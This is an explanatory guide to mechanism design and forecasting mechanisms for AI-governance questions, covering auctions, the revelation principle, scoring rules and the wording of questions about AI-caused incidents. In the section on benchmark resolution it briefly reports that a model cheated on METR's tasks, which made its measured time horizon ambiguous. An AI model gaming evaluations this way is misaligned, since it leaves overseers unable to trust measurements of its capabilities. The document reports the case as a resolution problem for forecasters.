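# Mechanism design and forecasting mechanisms for AI governance questions, and what to study to work on them

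## What mechanism design and forecasting mechanisms are

Mechanism design is the branch of economics in which researchers start from a result that someone wants and look for rules under which self-interested people, each with private information, will bring it about. In game theory, its parent subject, researchers usually take the rules as given and work out how people will play. Economists have applied mechanism design to auctions, the regulation of monopolies and voting.

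Forecasting-mechanism design applies the same thinking to beliefs. The goal is an accurate probability, and the rules set how much each person is paid for what they report. Suppose a government wants to know how likely it is that AI will cause an incident with over $1 billion of damage by the end of 2030, and how much compulsory outside audits of AI developers would lower that probability. Engineers at AI companies, insurers, security researchers and experienced forecasters each hold some of the evidence. Some of them would have to work to turn it into a number, and some would prefer the government to hear a low number or a high one. If the government simply asks them, it gets a mixture of knowledge, guesswork and advocacy, so a forecasting mechanism is meant to pay them for the knowledge.

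### The parts of a mechanism

Leonid Hurwicz, the economist whose work founded the field, defined a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule known beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's economics Nobel, builds on this definition. The outcome includes what happens (who wins the contract, what probability the government publishes) and who pays whom. A participant's *type* is her private information, such as what an item is worth to her, what a safety test would cost her, or what she has seen of a risk. Her *strategy* is a plan for what message to send for each type she might have. Other participants cannot see her type, so they must consider her whole plan.

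These terms apply to a wide range of cases. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) treat an AI regulator as the designer and a company selling an AI model as the participant. The company's type is the full probability distribution of test results its system would produce, but the regulator sees only a finite sample from it. The outcome is whether the company enters the market.

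### An auction with three bids

The second-price auction is the standard first example because it is easy to verify that bidding honestly is the best strategy. Suppose an outside auditor has one free slot this quarter and three AI companies want it. The slot is worth $100,000 to company A, $70,000 to B and $40,000 to C. Each submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder gets the slot and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the slot is worth to them, A wins, pays $70,000 and comes out $30,000 ahead.

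Could A do better with some other bid, if B and C bid honestly?

| A's bid | What happens | A's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | A wins and pays $70,000 | $30,000 |
| $100,000 (honest) | A wins and pays $70,000 | $30,000 |
| $80,000 | A wins and pays $70,000 | $30,000 |
| $60,000 | B wins | $0 |

No bid does better than the honest one. This is true for B too, because B could win only by bidding above $100,000, and would then pay $100,000 for something worth $70,000 to B.

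In general, a bidder who values the item at v and faces a highest rival bid of h gains v − h if she wins and zero if she loses. Her own bid affects only whether she wins, not the price. She wants to win exactly when v is greater than h, and bidding v achieves this without her having to know or guess h. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where the winner pays her own bid, A would gain nothing from an honest bid and would try to bid just above $70,000, which requires guessing what B will bid.

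The argument assumes that the bidders act separately and that the seller is honest. If A bribes B to bid zero, the price falls to $40,000. If the auditor plants a fake bid of $99,000, A's gain shrinks to $1,000.

### When honesty is the best move

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if each participant does best by reporting honestly. The second-price auction is incentive compatible in dominant strategies, which means that honesty is best whatever the others do. Incentive compatibility in Bayesian equilibrium is a weaker requirement. Honesty only has to be best on average for a participant who expects the others to be honest and assigns probabilities to their possible types.

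*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson's Nobel lecture (2007), illustrates the difference with a trade between two people. The seller's object is worth either $0 or $80 to him, and the buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each knows their own value and considers the other's two possible values equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's reported value is higher, has them trade at the price halfway between the two.

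This fails, although it looks fair, because the seller who values the object at $0 will lie even when the buyer is honest. If he is honest, he sells at $10 half the time and at $50 half the time, for an average of $30. If he claims a value of $80, he loses the sale to the $20 buyer but sells to the $100 buyer at $90, for an average of $45.

The mediator can repair the plan, at a price. Call a trader eager if he or she is the type with more to gain (the $0 seller, the $100 buyer). Let two eager traders always trade at $50. When only one of them is eager, let the trade go through with probability q, and give the eager trader a profit of y. An honest eager seller then expects 0.5qy + 25, and a lying one expects 0.5q(100 − y). Honesty is at least as good as lying when

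q ≤ 25 / (50 − y).

A higher y permits a higher q, but y can't exceed $20, because it is the price the $20 buyer pays when she meets the $0 seller, and she would refuse to pay more. At y = 20 the formula gives q = 5/6. The eager seller then expects $33.33 whether he lies or not, so he has no reason to lie. But one time in twelve, two people who would both have gained from a trade don't make one. Myerson shows that no incentive-compatible plan can make such failures rarer.

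This plan encourages honesty only if the reports stay secret. If the seller overheard the buyer report $100 before making his own report, claiming $80 would be worth 5/6 × $80, or about $67, to him, compared with $50 for telling the truth. In the second-price auction, bidding truthfully would still be best even if a bidder overheard another bid. This difference matters for forecasting because experts on a subject like AI risk read one another's work and talk to each other.

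The ceiling on y is a *participation constraint*, which requires that each participant expect to do at least as well by joining as by staying out. This constraint is easy to neglect when the participants are forecasters. An engineer with first-hand knowledge of near misses would give up her evenings to join a forecasting panel and might risk her job. If the payment does not make up for that, she will not join, and the panel will be made up of people who know less.

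Getting honest reports may also cost the organiser money. Suppose three companies are considering a shared database of AI incidents that costs $100,000 and is worth $50,000, $40,000 and $30,000 to them. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves devised a rule for such cases in the early 1970s: build if the reported values exceed the cost, and charge each participant the cost minus what everyone else reported. The companies would pay $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000. Each gains $20,000, which equals the whole group's surplus, so each wants what is best for the group and has no reason to misreport. But the payments total only $60,000, leaving $40,000 to be found elsewhere. The rule lacks *budget balance*, which requires the money coming in to cover the money going out. Economists later found a version that balances, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recounts, but honesty in it is only a Bayesian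 equilibrium and some participants would rather stay out. Impossibility theorems show that this conflict is general. Forecasting schemes often avoid it because a sponsor is willing to pay for the answer.

### The revelation principle

A designer could choose among endless mechanisms, with rounds of bidding, haggling, votes and side payments. The revelation principle narrows the search. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a *direct* mechanism, which only asks people to report their types, where honesty is an equilibrium and leads to the same outcome for every combination of types.

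The proof starts from the original equilibrium, in which a participant of type t sends some message m(t). In the new mechanism, she tells a mediator her type, and the mediator sends the matching message for her. If she could gain by reporting a false type s, the mediator would send m(s), so she could have gained in the original mechanism by sending m(s) herself. But m(t) was already her best message there, so she cannot gain by lying, and honest reporting is an equilibrium.

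This is most useful for showing that a goal cannot be achieved. If no honest direct mechanism achieves it, no arrangement of bargaining rounds will either. Myerson's one-in-twelve result therefore holds for every way of conducting that trade, including those in which people lie.

One practical limit of the principle is that an honest equilibrium may exist alongside bad ones. Even the second-price auction has bad equilibria. If B bids $200,000 and the other two bid zero, B gets the slot for nothing, and A cannot gain by bidding more, because winning would cost $200,000. A would have to be timid to bid zero, since an honest bid would cost A nothing, but no bidder has a reason to change. In other mechanisms the bad equilibria are more tempting. Theorists have found infinitely many equilibria in the double auction, where buyer and seller each name a price, with gains from trade ranging from the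 best attainable down to zero. The Academy's survey also cites implicit collusion among bidders in the British electricity market. In forecasting, a scheme that pays experts for agreeing with one another may have one equilibrium in which everyone is honest and another in which everyone reports 10% without looking at any evidence. Eric Maskin's 1977 work began the study of when a designer can make all the equilibria good.

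The proof also assumes a mediator whom everyone trusts to keep reports confidential and follow the plan. AI companies may not trust a government agency that way when it asks about their own failures.

### Hidden information and hidden effort

In the auction and the trade, people already know something and need a reason to reveal it. Economists call this hidden information, or adverse selection. Hidden effort, or moral hazard, is the problem of getting people to do work that no one can observe.

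Myerson gives an example with a project that costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. It succeeds half the time if the manager is diligent and a quarter of the time if he is negligent, but negligence gives him private perks worth 30. With diligence, the project returns 120 on average, so it is worth doing. Suppose the manager has no money of his own and receives a bonus w if the project succeeds. He prefers diligence only if w/2 is at least w/4 + 30, so the bonus must be at least 120. That costs the investors 60 on average, but the project's average surplus is only 20, so they would lose 40 and do not invest. The project becomes viable only if the manager can put more than 40 of his own money at risk.

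Forecasters have the same problem with research. Someone who has read nothing about AI incidents can honestly report a rough guess. A payment rule that makes honesty her best choice may still reward accuracy too little to make a week of reading worthwhile.

Solving one problem can worsen the other. In a variant of the example, the manager's competence is hidden but his effort is not an issue. A normal wage with no bonus then solves the problem, because an incompetent manager gains nothing by posing as a competent one. Myerson concludes that ownership encourages effort but makes honest communication harder. An engineer who holds shares in her AI company has good reason to study its risks closely, but also a reason to keep quiet about what she finds.

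### The common prior

Bayesian equilibrium requires participants to have probabilities for one another's types. Economists usually derive these from a *common prior*, which means that everyone starts from the same probabilities and differs only in the evidence they have seen since. The even odds in Myerson's trade are an example.

Suppose that everyone starts at 10% for the billion-dollar incident. One forecaster then hears of a serious near miss. She thinks she would hear such a thing with probability 60% if the incident is on its way and 20% if it is not. By Bayes' rule her new probability is

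(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

If her prior is common knowledge, others can infer from her answer of 25% that her evidence tripled the odds, from 1:9 to 3:9. Suppose a second forecaster also reports 25%, based on a separate near miss that is independent of hers given the eventual outcome. Anyone who sees both reports can triple the odds twice, to 9:9, and arrive at 50%. The average of the two reports would be 25%, which reflects only one near miss.

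All of that depends on the shared starting point, or common prior, which the second-price auction does not need. Without it, a report of 25% could come from someone who has seen evidence or from someone who was pessimistic to begin with, and the calculation no longer works. People who think about AI risk disagree widely before seeing any particular evidence, so a mechanism that needs a common prior is less reliable here than in a textbook example.

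### Preferences and beliefs

Most of classical mechanism design elicits preferences. No later event will show that the auditor's slot was worth $100,000 to company A, so the auction has to give A a reason to report its value honestly by tying what A gets to what it reports.

Beliefs are often easier to elicit, because they can be checked against what happens. By 2031 the incident will have happened or not, and a sponsor can compare the outcome with what each forecaster said. One outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a forecast. If a forecaster gives a 25% chance of rain every day, a single dry day doesn't discredit her, though a year without rain would. Payment based on one outcome can still encourage an honest report, because the forecaster has to choose her report before she knows the outcome. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula whose expected value is highest when she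 reports what she believes. It works with a single forecaster and doesn't require a common prior.

Beliefs are also harder to elicit because forecasters can learn from each other. In the simplest auctions, the slot is worth the same to A even after A learns how much B values it, but a forecaster who learns what another has seen should change their own probability. Forecasters therefore have a reason to wait, copy others, or withhold what they know. They may also misreport to influence policy. For example, someone who opposes regulation may report a low number if they expect a high one to lead to it.

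### Where the ideas came from

On the preference side, Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that economic institutions serve to communicate information scattered among many people. Hurwicz expressed that idea mathematically in 1960. William Vickrey analysed the second-price auction in 1961, and Hurwicz added incentive compatibility to his framework in 1972. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. Several people extended it, including Roger Myerson, who developed its most general form. Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics.

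The study of how to elicit beliefs began with weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were "hedging" against the systems that graded them, because it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather. He proposed a squared-error score for stated probabilities that would give them no reason to hedge. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested a logarithmic score in 1952, and the statistician Leonard Savage set out a general theory of such scores in 1971. In the early 2000s the economist Robin Hanson combined scoring rules with markets by turning the rules into an automatic market maker.

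### Four facts that decide which mechanism suits a question

The choice of mechanism depends mostly on whether and when anyone can check the answer, whether the forecast will affect a decision, and whether the forecasters have a stake in it.

People can check the answer to the billion-dollar question if someone writes down in advance what counts as AI-caused and whose damage estimate decides. The audit question can't be checked this way, because the country will either require audits or not, and nobody will observe what 2030 would have been like under the other choice. Where no check exists, a sponsor has to compare people's reports with one another, which brings back the bad equilibria.

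Even when a forecast can eventually be checked, a payment due in 2031 gives forecasters little reason to research carefully in 2026. For questions about human extinction, nobody would be alive to collect a payment for correctly predicting it.

A forecast can also make itself less accurate by affecting a decision. Suppose a forecast of a 25% chance of an incident persuades a legislature to require audits, and the audits prevent the incident. The forecaster then scores badly even though the forecast was useful, unless the question specified from the start which policy it assumed.

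A forecaster's financial stakes outside the mechanism can outweigh the payments inside it. If an engineer holds $2 million in company shares and thinks an honest forecast would lower their value by 1%, she expects to lose $20,000 by being honest, and a $500 prize for accuracy would not make up for that loss.

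## Turning an AI governance question into one that can be forecast

A legislator may worry that AI could cause a disaster. To turn that worry into a question a forecasting mechanism can pay out on, someone has to pick the decision the forecast would inform, find a checkable outcome that bears on that decision, and write resolution rules that leave little room for dispute.

### Decisions a forecast can serve

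A forecast is worth paying for only if some plausible answer would change what somebody does. Pricing risk is the simplest case. Suppose an insurer promises to pay $1 billion if the billion-dollar incident happens by the end of 2030. The promise costs the insurer $100 million on average if the probability is 10%, and $150 million if it is 15%.

A choice among policies often depends on a narrower question, such as whether an effect exceeds a threshold. If compulsory audits would cost $60 million in total and a qualifying incident costs $3 billion on average, audits pay for themselves once they lower the probability of an incident by more than two percentage points. The legislature mostly needs to know whether the reduction would exceed that threshold.

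Forecasts can also help set thresholds and time new rules. The forum post *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* sketches a US law that would bar developers from publicly releasing a model above a set level of dangerous capability until outside auditors had tested it. The auditors would test whether users could draw out that capability and how easily someone could gain access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever sets the level needs to know how much more likely serious harm is just above it than just below it. If training enough auditors takes two years, the government also needs a forecast of when the first model will cross that level.

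Forecasts help little when officials would act the same way whether the probability was 5% or 40%, or when people disagree about how much risk the public should bear to speed up medical research.

### Rigour against relevance

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance in forecasting questions. A question is rigorous if people can settle it beyond dispute, and relevant if the answer matters to a decision. The most relevant questions may take decades to settle. Whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 matters enormously, for example, but the answer would come too late to pay forecasters for accuracy. Questions that settle in months are often of doubtful relevance. Anyone can check which model tops a leaderboard in March, but few legislators would act differently because of the answer.

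Karger and colleagues recommend a portfolio that includes early-warning indicators people can check soon. Each indicator should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with the other indicators, so that it adds new information. For questions that nobody can check in time, they suggest having skilled forecasters predict one another's answers. They admit that no one knows how quickly the link between early indicators and distant outcomes weakens.

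The question about a billion-dollar loss is a compromise between the two. The end of 2030 is soon enough for a sponsor to pay out on the result, and a loss that large would get a legislature's attention. But the question is not rigorous until someone writes down what it means.

### The billion-dollar question in full

The hardest word is "caused". Suppose criminals use an AI model to write malicious software that costs hospitals $1.2 billion. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, list several wordings that would treat this event differently:

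- One question from a forecasting platform requires an "AI malfunction". The model did what the criminals wanted, so the answer is No.
- A wording by the institute's own staff counts an incident unless later analyses attribute it entirely to human error or malice. Lawyers could argue over that for months.
- The institute's definition of AI-caused extinction covers events that would have been extremely unlikely but for AI's substantial involvement. Applied to the hospitals, it gives Yes if the criminals could not have managed without the model.

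Outside auditors would look for models that help criminals as well as models that malfunction, so a sponsor interested in audits should count both. The rules could then read as follows.

1. The question resolves Yes if a single incident does more than $1 billion of AI-caused damage between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030. Otherwise it resolves No.
2. An incident is one event, or a series of events within twelve months that share an AI system, a flaw or a group of attackers.
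3. An AI system is a machine-learning model together with the software that acts on its output. Damage is AI-caused if, more likely than not, it would not have happened without the AI system's actions or output. Malfunction, unauthorised action by an AI agent and deliberate misuse all count.
4. Damage means stolen money, medical treatment, and the cost of repairs, recovery and interrupted business, in 2026 US dollars. It excludes falls in share prices, fines, legal settlements, lost jobs and any value placed on lives.
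5. The damage figure comes from the official report of a government body in the worst-affected country. If there is none, the panel described below takes the median of published estimates from at least two insurers or loss-modelling firms, and failing that makes its own estimate. If a source gives a range, the panel uses the midpoint.
6. Only evidence that is public by 30 June 2031 counts.
7. A panel of three (an accident investigator, a loss adjuster and a lawyer), whom the sponsor names before the question opens, settles all disputes by majority vote. It publishes its decision and reasons by 30 September 2031, and there is no appeal. Members may not forecast on the question, hold a financial stake in an AI developer or have close personal ties to its managers. The sponsor names substitutes in advance. If the evidence does not show that a condition holds, the panel resolves the question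 No.

The audit half of the question needs a definition too. "Compulsory outside audits" could mean that from 1 January 2028 US law forbids the public release of an AI model until an auditor with no stake in the developer has tested its dangerous capabilities and its security. If the law would cover only the largest models, the sponsor should also ask about damage from those models alone.

McCaslin and colleagues' question writers drafted several versions of each question and looked for events that would wrongly produce a Yes or a No. Without the exclusion in rule 4, a developer that pays $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims over its training data would produce a wrong Yes. A wrong No is still possible if a medical AI system kills 300 patients while doing little financial damage. Some of the study's wordings include a death count as an alternative to the dollar figure. A sponsor who cares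 about deaths could instead ask a second question about them, which would give each risk its own forecast.

Even careful rules leave some chance of a wrong verdict, and the forecaster's payment depends on the verdict. Suppose a forecaster believes the incident has a 10% chance of happening. She thinks the panel would miss a real one 20% of the time, and would wrongly declare one 5% of the time when none had occurred. Her honest probability that the question resolves Yes is

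0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%.

More than a third of that figure comes from the panel's mistakes. For an incident with a true probability of 1%, the same error rates give 5.75%, nearly all of it from mistakes, so a sponsor should spend more on the rules when the event is rarer. The errors also make differences between policies look smaller. A true fall of two percentage points would show up as a fall of only 1.5.

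### When one measurement gives several answers

Questions about benchmarks can be hard to resolve even though an organisation publishes a number, as two cases from 2026 show. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's figure was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. If a sponsor had asked whether the model's time horizon would exceed 24 hours, the answer would have been No under the first figure and Yes under the other two. Even a forecaster who understood the model perfectly would have had to guess how METR would treat cheating.

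The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments, with two harnesses. A harness is the software that presents a task to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features designed by OpenAI. A forecasting question that asked whether Astra would reach 90%, without specifying the harness, could defensibly have been resolved either way.

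The question writer can fix this by naming the publisher, the version of the test, the harness and how cheating is handled, and by specifying what happens if the publisher changes its method, publishes several figures or stops measuring. The choice of figure should depend on the decision the forecast is meant to inform. A regulator worried about what a well-equipped user can get out of a model may want the score with the best available harness, while one comparing developers needs scores from the same harness.

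Company promises cause a similar problem. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* began as an attempt to ask whether AI companies would break their safety commitments, but many commitments were too vague to break. Google DeepMind's framework at the time listed measures that "may" apply. Anthropic promised security that would make certain thieves "unlikely" to steal model weights, but gave no probability. The post therefore counts only actions that are introduced by words such as "will" or "shall" and that a company must take before it continues development or deployment. The question's dates are still inconsistent, because it closes at the end of 2027 but its definition includes commitments made up to the end of 2028. Writing each date in only one place prevents this.

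### Conditional trees and the Evidence Ratio

Even when near-term questions have clear rules, a sponsor needs to know which ones are relevant to the distant outcome. A *conditional tree* branches on nearer events and gives the probability of the outcome on each branch. In an illustration by Karger and colleagues, the first branch is whether AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030. The probability of explosive economic growth by 2045 is 45% if it does and 10% if it does not. They also show a useless tree, which starts with whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series and gives a 15% probability of explosive growth either way.

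To grade a branching event A, Karger and colleagues ask several skilled forecasters for the probability of the outcome X if A happens, p(X|A), and if it does not, p(X|not A). They then calculate

Evidence Ratio = |mean p(X|A) − mean p(X|not A)| / (ε + average of the two standard deviations).

The standard deviations measure how much the forecasters disagree within each branch, and ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. A branching event is good if the forecasts differ widely between branches and the forecasters largely agree within each branch.

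The table applies this to the billion-dollar question, with invented answers from three forecasters.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance of event | Forecasts if it happens | Forecasts if not | Evidence Ratio | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused incident costs over $100 million | 10% | 30%, 35%, 40% | 6%, 8%, 10% | 7.7 | 7.2% |
| Red Sox win the 2027 World Series | 5% | 8%, 11%, 13% | 8%, 11%, 13% | 0 | 0% |
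| AI agent shuts down a national power grid | 0.1% | 93%, 95%, 97% | 8%, 11%, 13% | 37 | 0.6% |

In the first row, the means are 35% and 8% and the standard deviations are 5 and 2 points, so the ratio is 27/3.5, or 7.7. The power-grid question scores almost five times higher, but a sponsor would learn little by asking it because the answer will almost certainly be No. The formula leaves out how likely the event is. Karger and colleagues recognise this problem in a footnote, advising question writers to avoid events with minuscule probabilities.

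The last column uses a measure that does take the event's probability into account, the *value of information*. If q is the probability of the event, p the current probability of the outcome, and p₁ and p₀ its probabilities with and without the event, then

value of information = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀),

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). H measures uncertainty: it is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 at certainty. Dividing the result by H(p) gives the share of the present uncertainty that a forecaster expects the answer to remove.

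### What the Forecasting Research Institute found

McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to test whether interviews with experts yield better questions about AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) for about an hour each. Interviewees gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. The institute's staff turned these into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about twenty minutes on each one in a shortlist. Eleven experts answered smaller samples from the shortlist.

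The superforecasters also rated popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The most informative question was about AI systems killing over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world then responding ineffectively. Superforecasters expected its answer to remove 6.3% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the most informative platform question.

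A single forecaster can change these averages a lot. A question about AI systems cutting many people off from their money, votes or freedom of movement scored 3.6%, but the average is about 0.5% without one superforecaster. That superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The experts also expected to learn much more than the superforecasters did from whether anyone had built an aligned general AI system by 2070 (14.7% against 0.4%).

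All these scores depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds. Many of the superforecasters at first gave conditional probabilities that contradicted their overall forecast. The institute proposes to survey participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether their views have changed as they predicted.

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) instead measured actual changes of belief. They had eight AI models write a branching question for each of 293 questions on Polymarket, a prediction market, and recorded how far the market price moved between the day before each answer became known and the day after. Branching questions too vague to resolve scored zero. More capable models wrote more informative questions, but the best only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing, and the weaker ones did not clearly beat it. The method also needs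 an active market in the final outcome, so it cannot grade branching questions for a distant AI risk that hardly anyone trades on.

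## Paying one forecaster for an honest probability

Suppose the sponsor hires a single forecaster, asks her how likely the billion-dollar incident is, and promises to pay her once the panel has ruled in 2031. A simple formula would pay her $1,000 times the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes 10% and reports 10%, she expects 0.10 × $100 + 0.90 × $900 = $820. If she reports zero instead, she expects 0.90 × $1,000 = $900. The formula therefore gives her a reason to lie, and anyone else who thinks the incident less likely than not would do best to report zero.

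### Two formulas that work

Write q for what she believes, r for what she reports, and x for the outcome, which is 1 if the incident happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule S(r, x) sets a payment for every combination of report and outcome. She expects

q S(r, 1) + (1 − q) S(r, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every possible q, no report gives her a higher expected payment than r = q. It is strictly proper if every other report gives her less. A flat fee of $500 is proper but not strictly proper, because she receives the same amount whatever she reports.

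The Brier score, turned into a payment, is 1 − (r − x)², in units of, say, $1,000. Her expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her report doesn't affect the last term, which depends only on her belief. The first term is zero when r = q and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper.

The log score pays ln r if the incident happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Her expected score is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r), and its slope as r changes is

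q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r) = (q − r) / (r(1 − r)).

The slope is positive while r is below q and negative once r is above it, so the single highest point is at r = q. (Both scores also appear in the literature as penalties, with the signs reversed. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use that convention.)

Neither proof requires the sponsor to know anything about the forecaster's evidence. But both assume that she wants the highest expected payment, and that neither she nor her forecast affects whether the event happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated the second assumption in 1956. It would fail if the forecaster were an engineer who could prevent the incident, or if her forecast brought about compulsory audits.

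### The tangent-line picture

There are infinitely many other proper rules, and all of them can be shown on a graph with the forecaster's belief q, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and expected payment in dollars on the vertical axis. Each possible report r gives a straight line from S(r, 0) at q = 0 to S(r, 1) at q = 1. A forecaster with belief q wants to make the report whose line is highest at q.

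Let G(q) be the height of the highest line at belief q. A curve made from the tops of straight lines is always convex, meaning it bends upwards like a bowl. If the rule is proper, the line for report r is the highest one at belief r. That line touches the curve at r and never rises above it, so it is a tangent to the curve at r.

The construction also works in reverse. Take any smooth convex curve G, draw the tangent at the reported probability, and read the two payments off its ends:

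S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r).

A forecaster who believes q and reports r expects a payment equal to the height at q of the tangent drawn at r. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so she can't expect more than G(q), which is her expected payment if she reports q. If the curve has no straight stretches, any other report gives her a strictly lower expected payment. At a kink, where many lines touch the curve without crossing it, the sponsor can use any of them as the tangent.

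For the Brier payment with a $1,000 unit, G is a U-shaped curve, with a height of $1,000 at probabilities of 0% and 100% and $750 at 50%. At 10%, its height is $910 and its slope is −$800. The tangent at that point has a height of $990 at 0% and $190 at 100%, which are the amounts a report of 10% pays if there is no incident and if there is one. For the log score, G is q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is the negative of H, the uncertainty measure used in value of information, apart from the base of the logarithm.

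McCarthy stated the characterisation for finitely many outcomes, and Savage developed it in 1971. Waghmare and Ziegel recount that Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery extended it in 2007 to outcomes of any kind, including continuous amounts. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) derives Gneiting and Raftery's theorem as a special case of a broader one about truthful mechanisms. In a second-price auction, an honest bidder's gain, plotted against her value, is also a convex curve. It is flat at zero up to the highest rival bid, then rises in a straight line.

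A lie lowers her average payment by the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent. For a small lie, that gap depends on how sharply the curve bends near her belief, so choosing a scoring rule means choosing where on the probability scale mistakes should cost more.

### Which rule for a rare event

The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, while the log curve bends more and more sharply towards 0 and 1. Suppose a forecaster believes that an incident has a 1% chance but reports 0.1%. Her expected Brier loss is 0.009² = 0.000081. Her expected log loss is

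0.01 ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 1 in 100 chance but reports 1 in 1,000. At $1,000 a unit, the lie costs her an average of 8 cents under the Brier score and $14 under the logarithmic score. The Brier score therefore gives her little financial reason to report honestly. For an insurer that has promised to pay $1 billion if the event happens, the two probabilities imply average costs of $10 million and $1 million.

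The two rules can also disagree about who is the better forecaster. Suppose 1% is correct, one forecaster reports 0.1% and another reports 3%.

| Report (1% is correct) | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.08 | $14.07 |
| 3% | $0.40 | $9.22 |

The Brier score ranks the first forecaster higher because that forecast is closer in percentage points, while the log score ranks the second higher because that forecast is closer as a ratio. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even after infinitely many questions, so a sponsor has to choose the rule based on how the forecast will be used.

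Karger and colleagues recommend log scoring for existential risks because it is sensitive at low probabilities. They also approve of its harshest feature, which is that a forecaster who reports zero for something that then happens scores minus infinity and can never recover. Under the Brier score, she could make up the loss on other questions. An infinite penalty may suit a tournament in which only reputation is at stake, but it can't be collected when forecasters are paid according to their scores.

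A sponsor who pays the log score in cash needs to set a lowest permitted report. If that floor is 0.01%, the worst score is −9.21, or −$9,210 at $1,000 per unit. The sponsor can require that much as a deposit or give it to the forecaster as a starting balance. With a starting balance, a forecaster who reports 1% keeps about $9,200 if nothing happens and $4,605 if the incident occurs. A forecaster who believes the probability is one in a million will report the floor of one in ten thousand. The Brier score needs no floor, but the sponsor would have to raise the unit from $1,000 to about $174,000 to make the lie about the 1% event cost $14.

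### Should underestimates cost more?

Missing a catastrophe is usually far worse than raising a false alarm, and Karger and colleagues report that some scholars want scoring rules for extinction risks to reflect this. Suppose the sponsor multiplies the Brier penalty by ten whenever the incident happens. The forecaster then minimises 10q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², and her best report is

r = 10q / (1 + 9q).

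If she believes 1%, she should report 9.2%, and if she believes 10%, she should report 53%. This calculation multiplies the odds by ten, so a reader who knew that every forecaster had done it could undo it. In practice, some would report what they believe and others would multiply the odds by less than ten, so a published 9% could mean a belief of 9%, 1% or anything in between.

Other scholars hold that such rules would ruin the field's credibility, and Karger and colleagues agree. They would account for the asymmetry after the forecasters finish and before officials decide. The legislature's two-point threshold for audits already does this. It reflects how much more an incident costs than the audits do, and anyone can see it and argue about it. If officials ignore every risk below 1%, Karger and colleagues want researchers to educate them rather than change the forecast. They also predict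 that people who consider extinction imminent will be the most eager both to overestimate its probability and to replace proper scoring rules with skewed ones.

This reply is convincing against any rule that gives a forecaster a reason to report something other than her belief, but it does not rule out all unequal penalties. Karger and colleagues describe proper rules as treating overestimates and underestimates symmetrically, which is true of the Brier score but not of the log score. Under the log score, a forecaster who believes 1% loses $14.07 in expected payment by reporting 0.1% and $2.62 by reporting 1.9%, which is equally far off, so her best choice is still to report 1%. Statisticians have designed other proper rules to reflect the relative harm of the two errors, by making the curve bend most sharply where a mistake would do the most harm.

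### Asking how much damage

An insurer also wants to know how large the loss might be. Suppose a forecaster thinks the worst AI-caused incident by the end of 2030 has a 90% chance of costing $100 million, a 9% chance of costing $2 billion and a 1% chance of costing $50 billion. Her mean is $770 million and her median is $100 million. If the sponsor asks for her "best guess", she could honestly give either, so the sponsor should name the statistic in the question and use a payment rule that rewards reporting it honestly.

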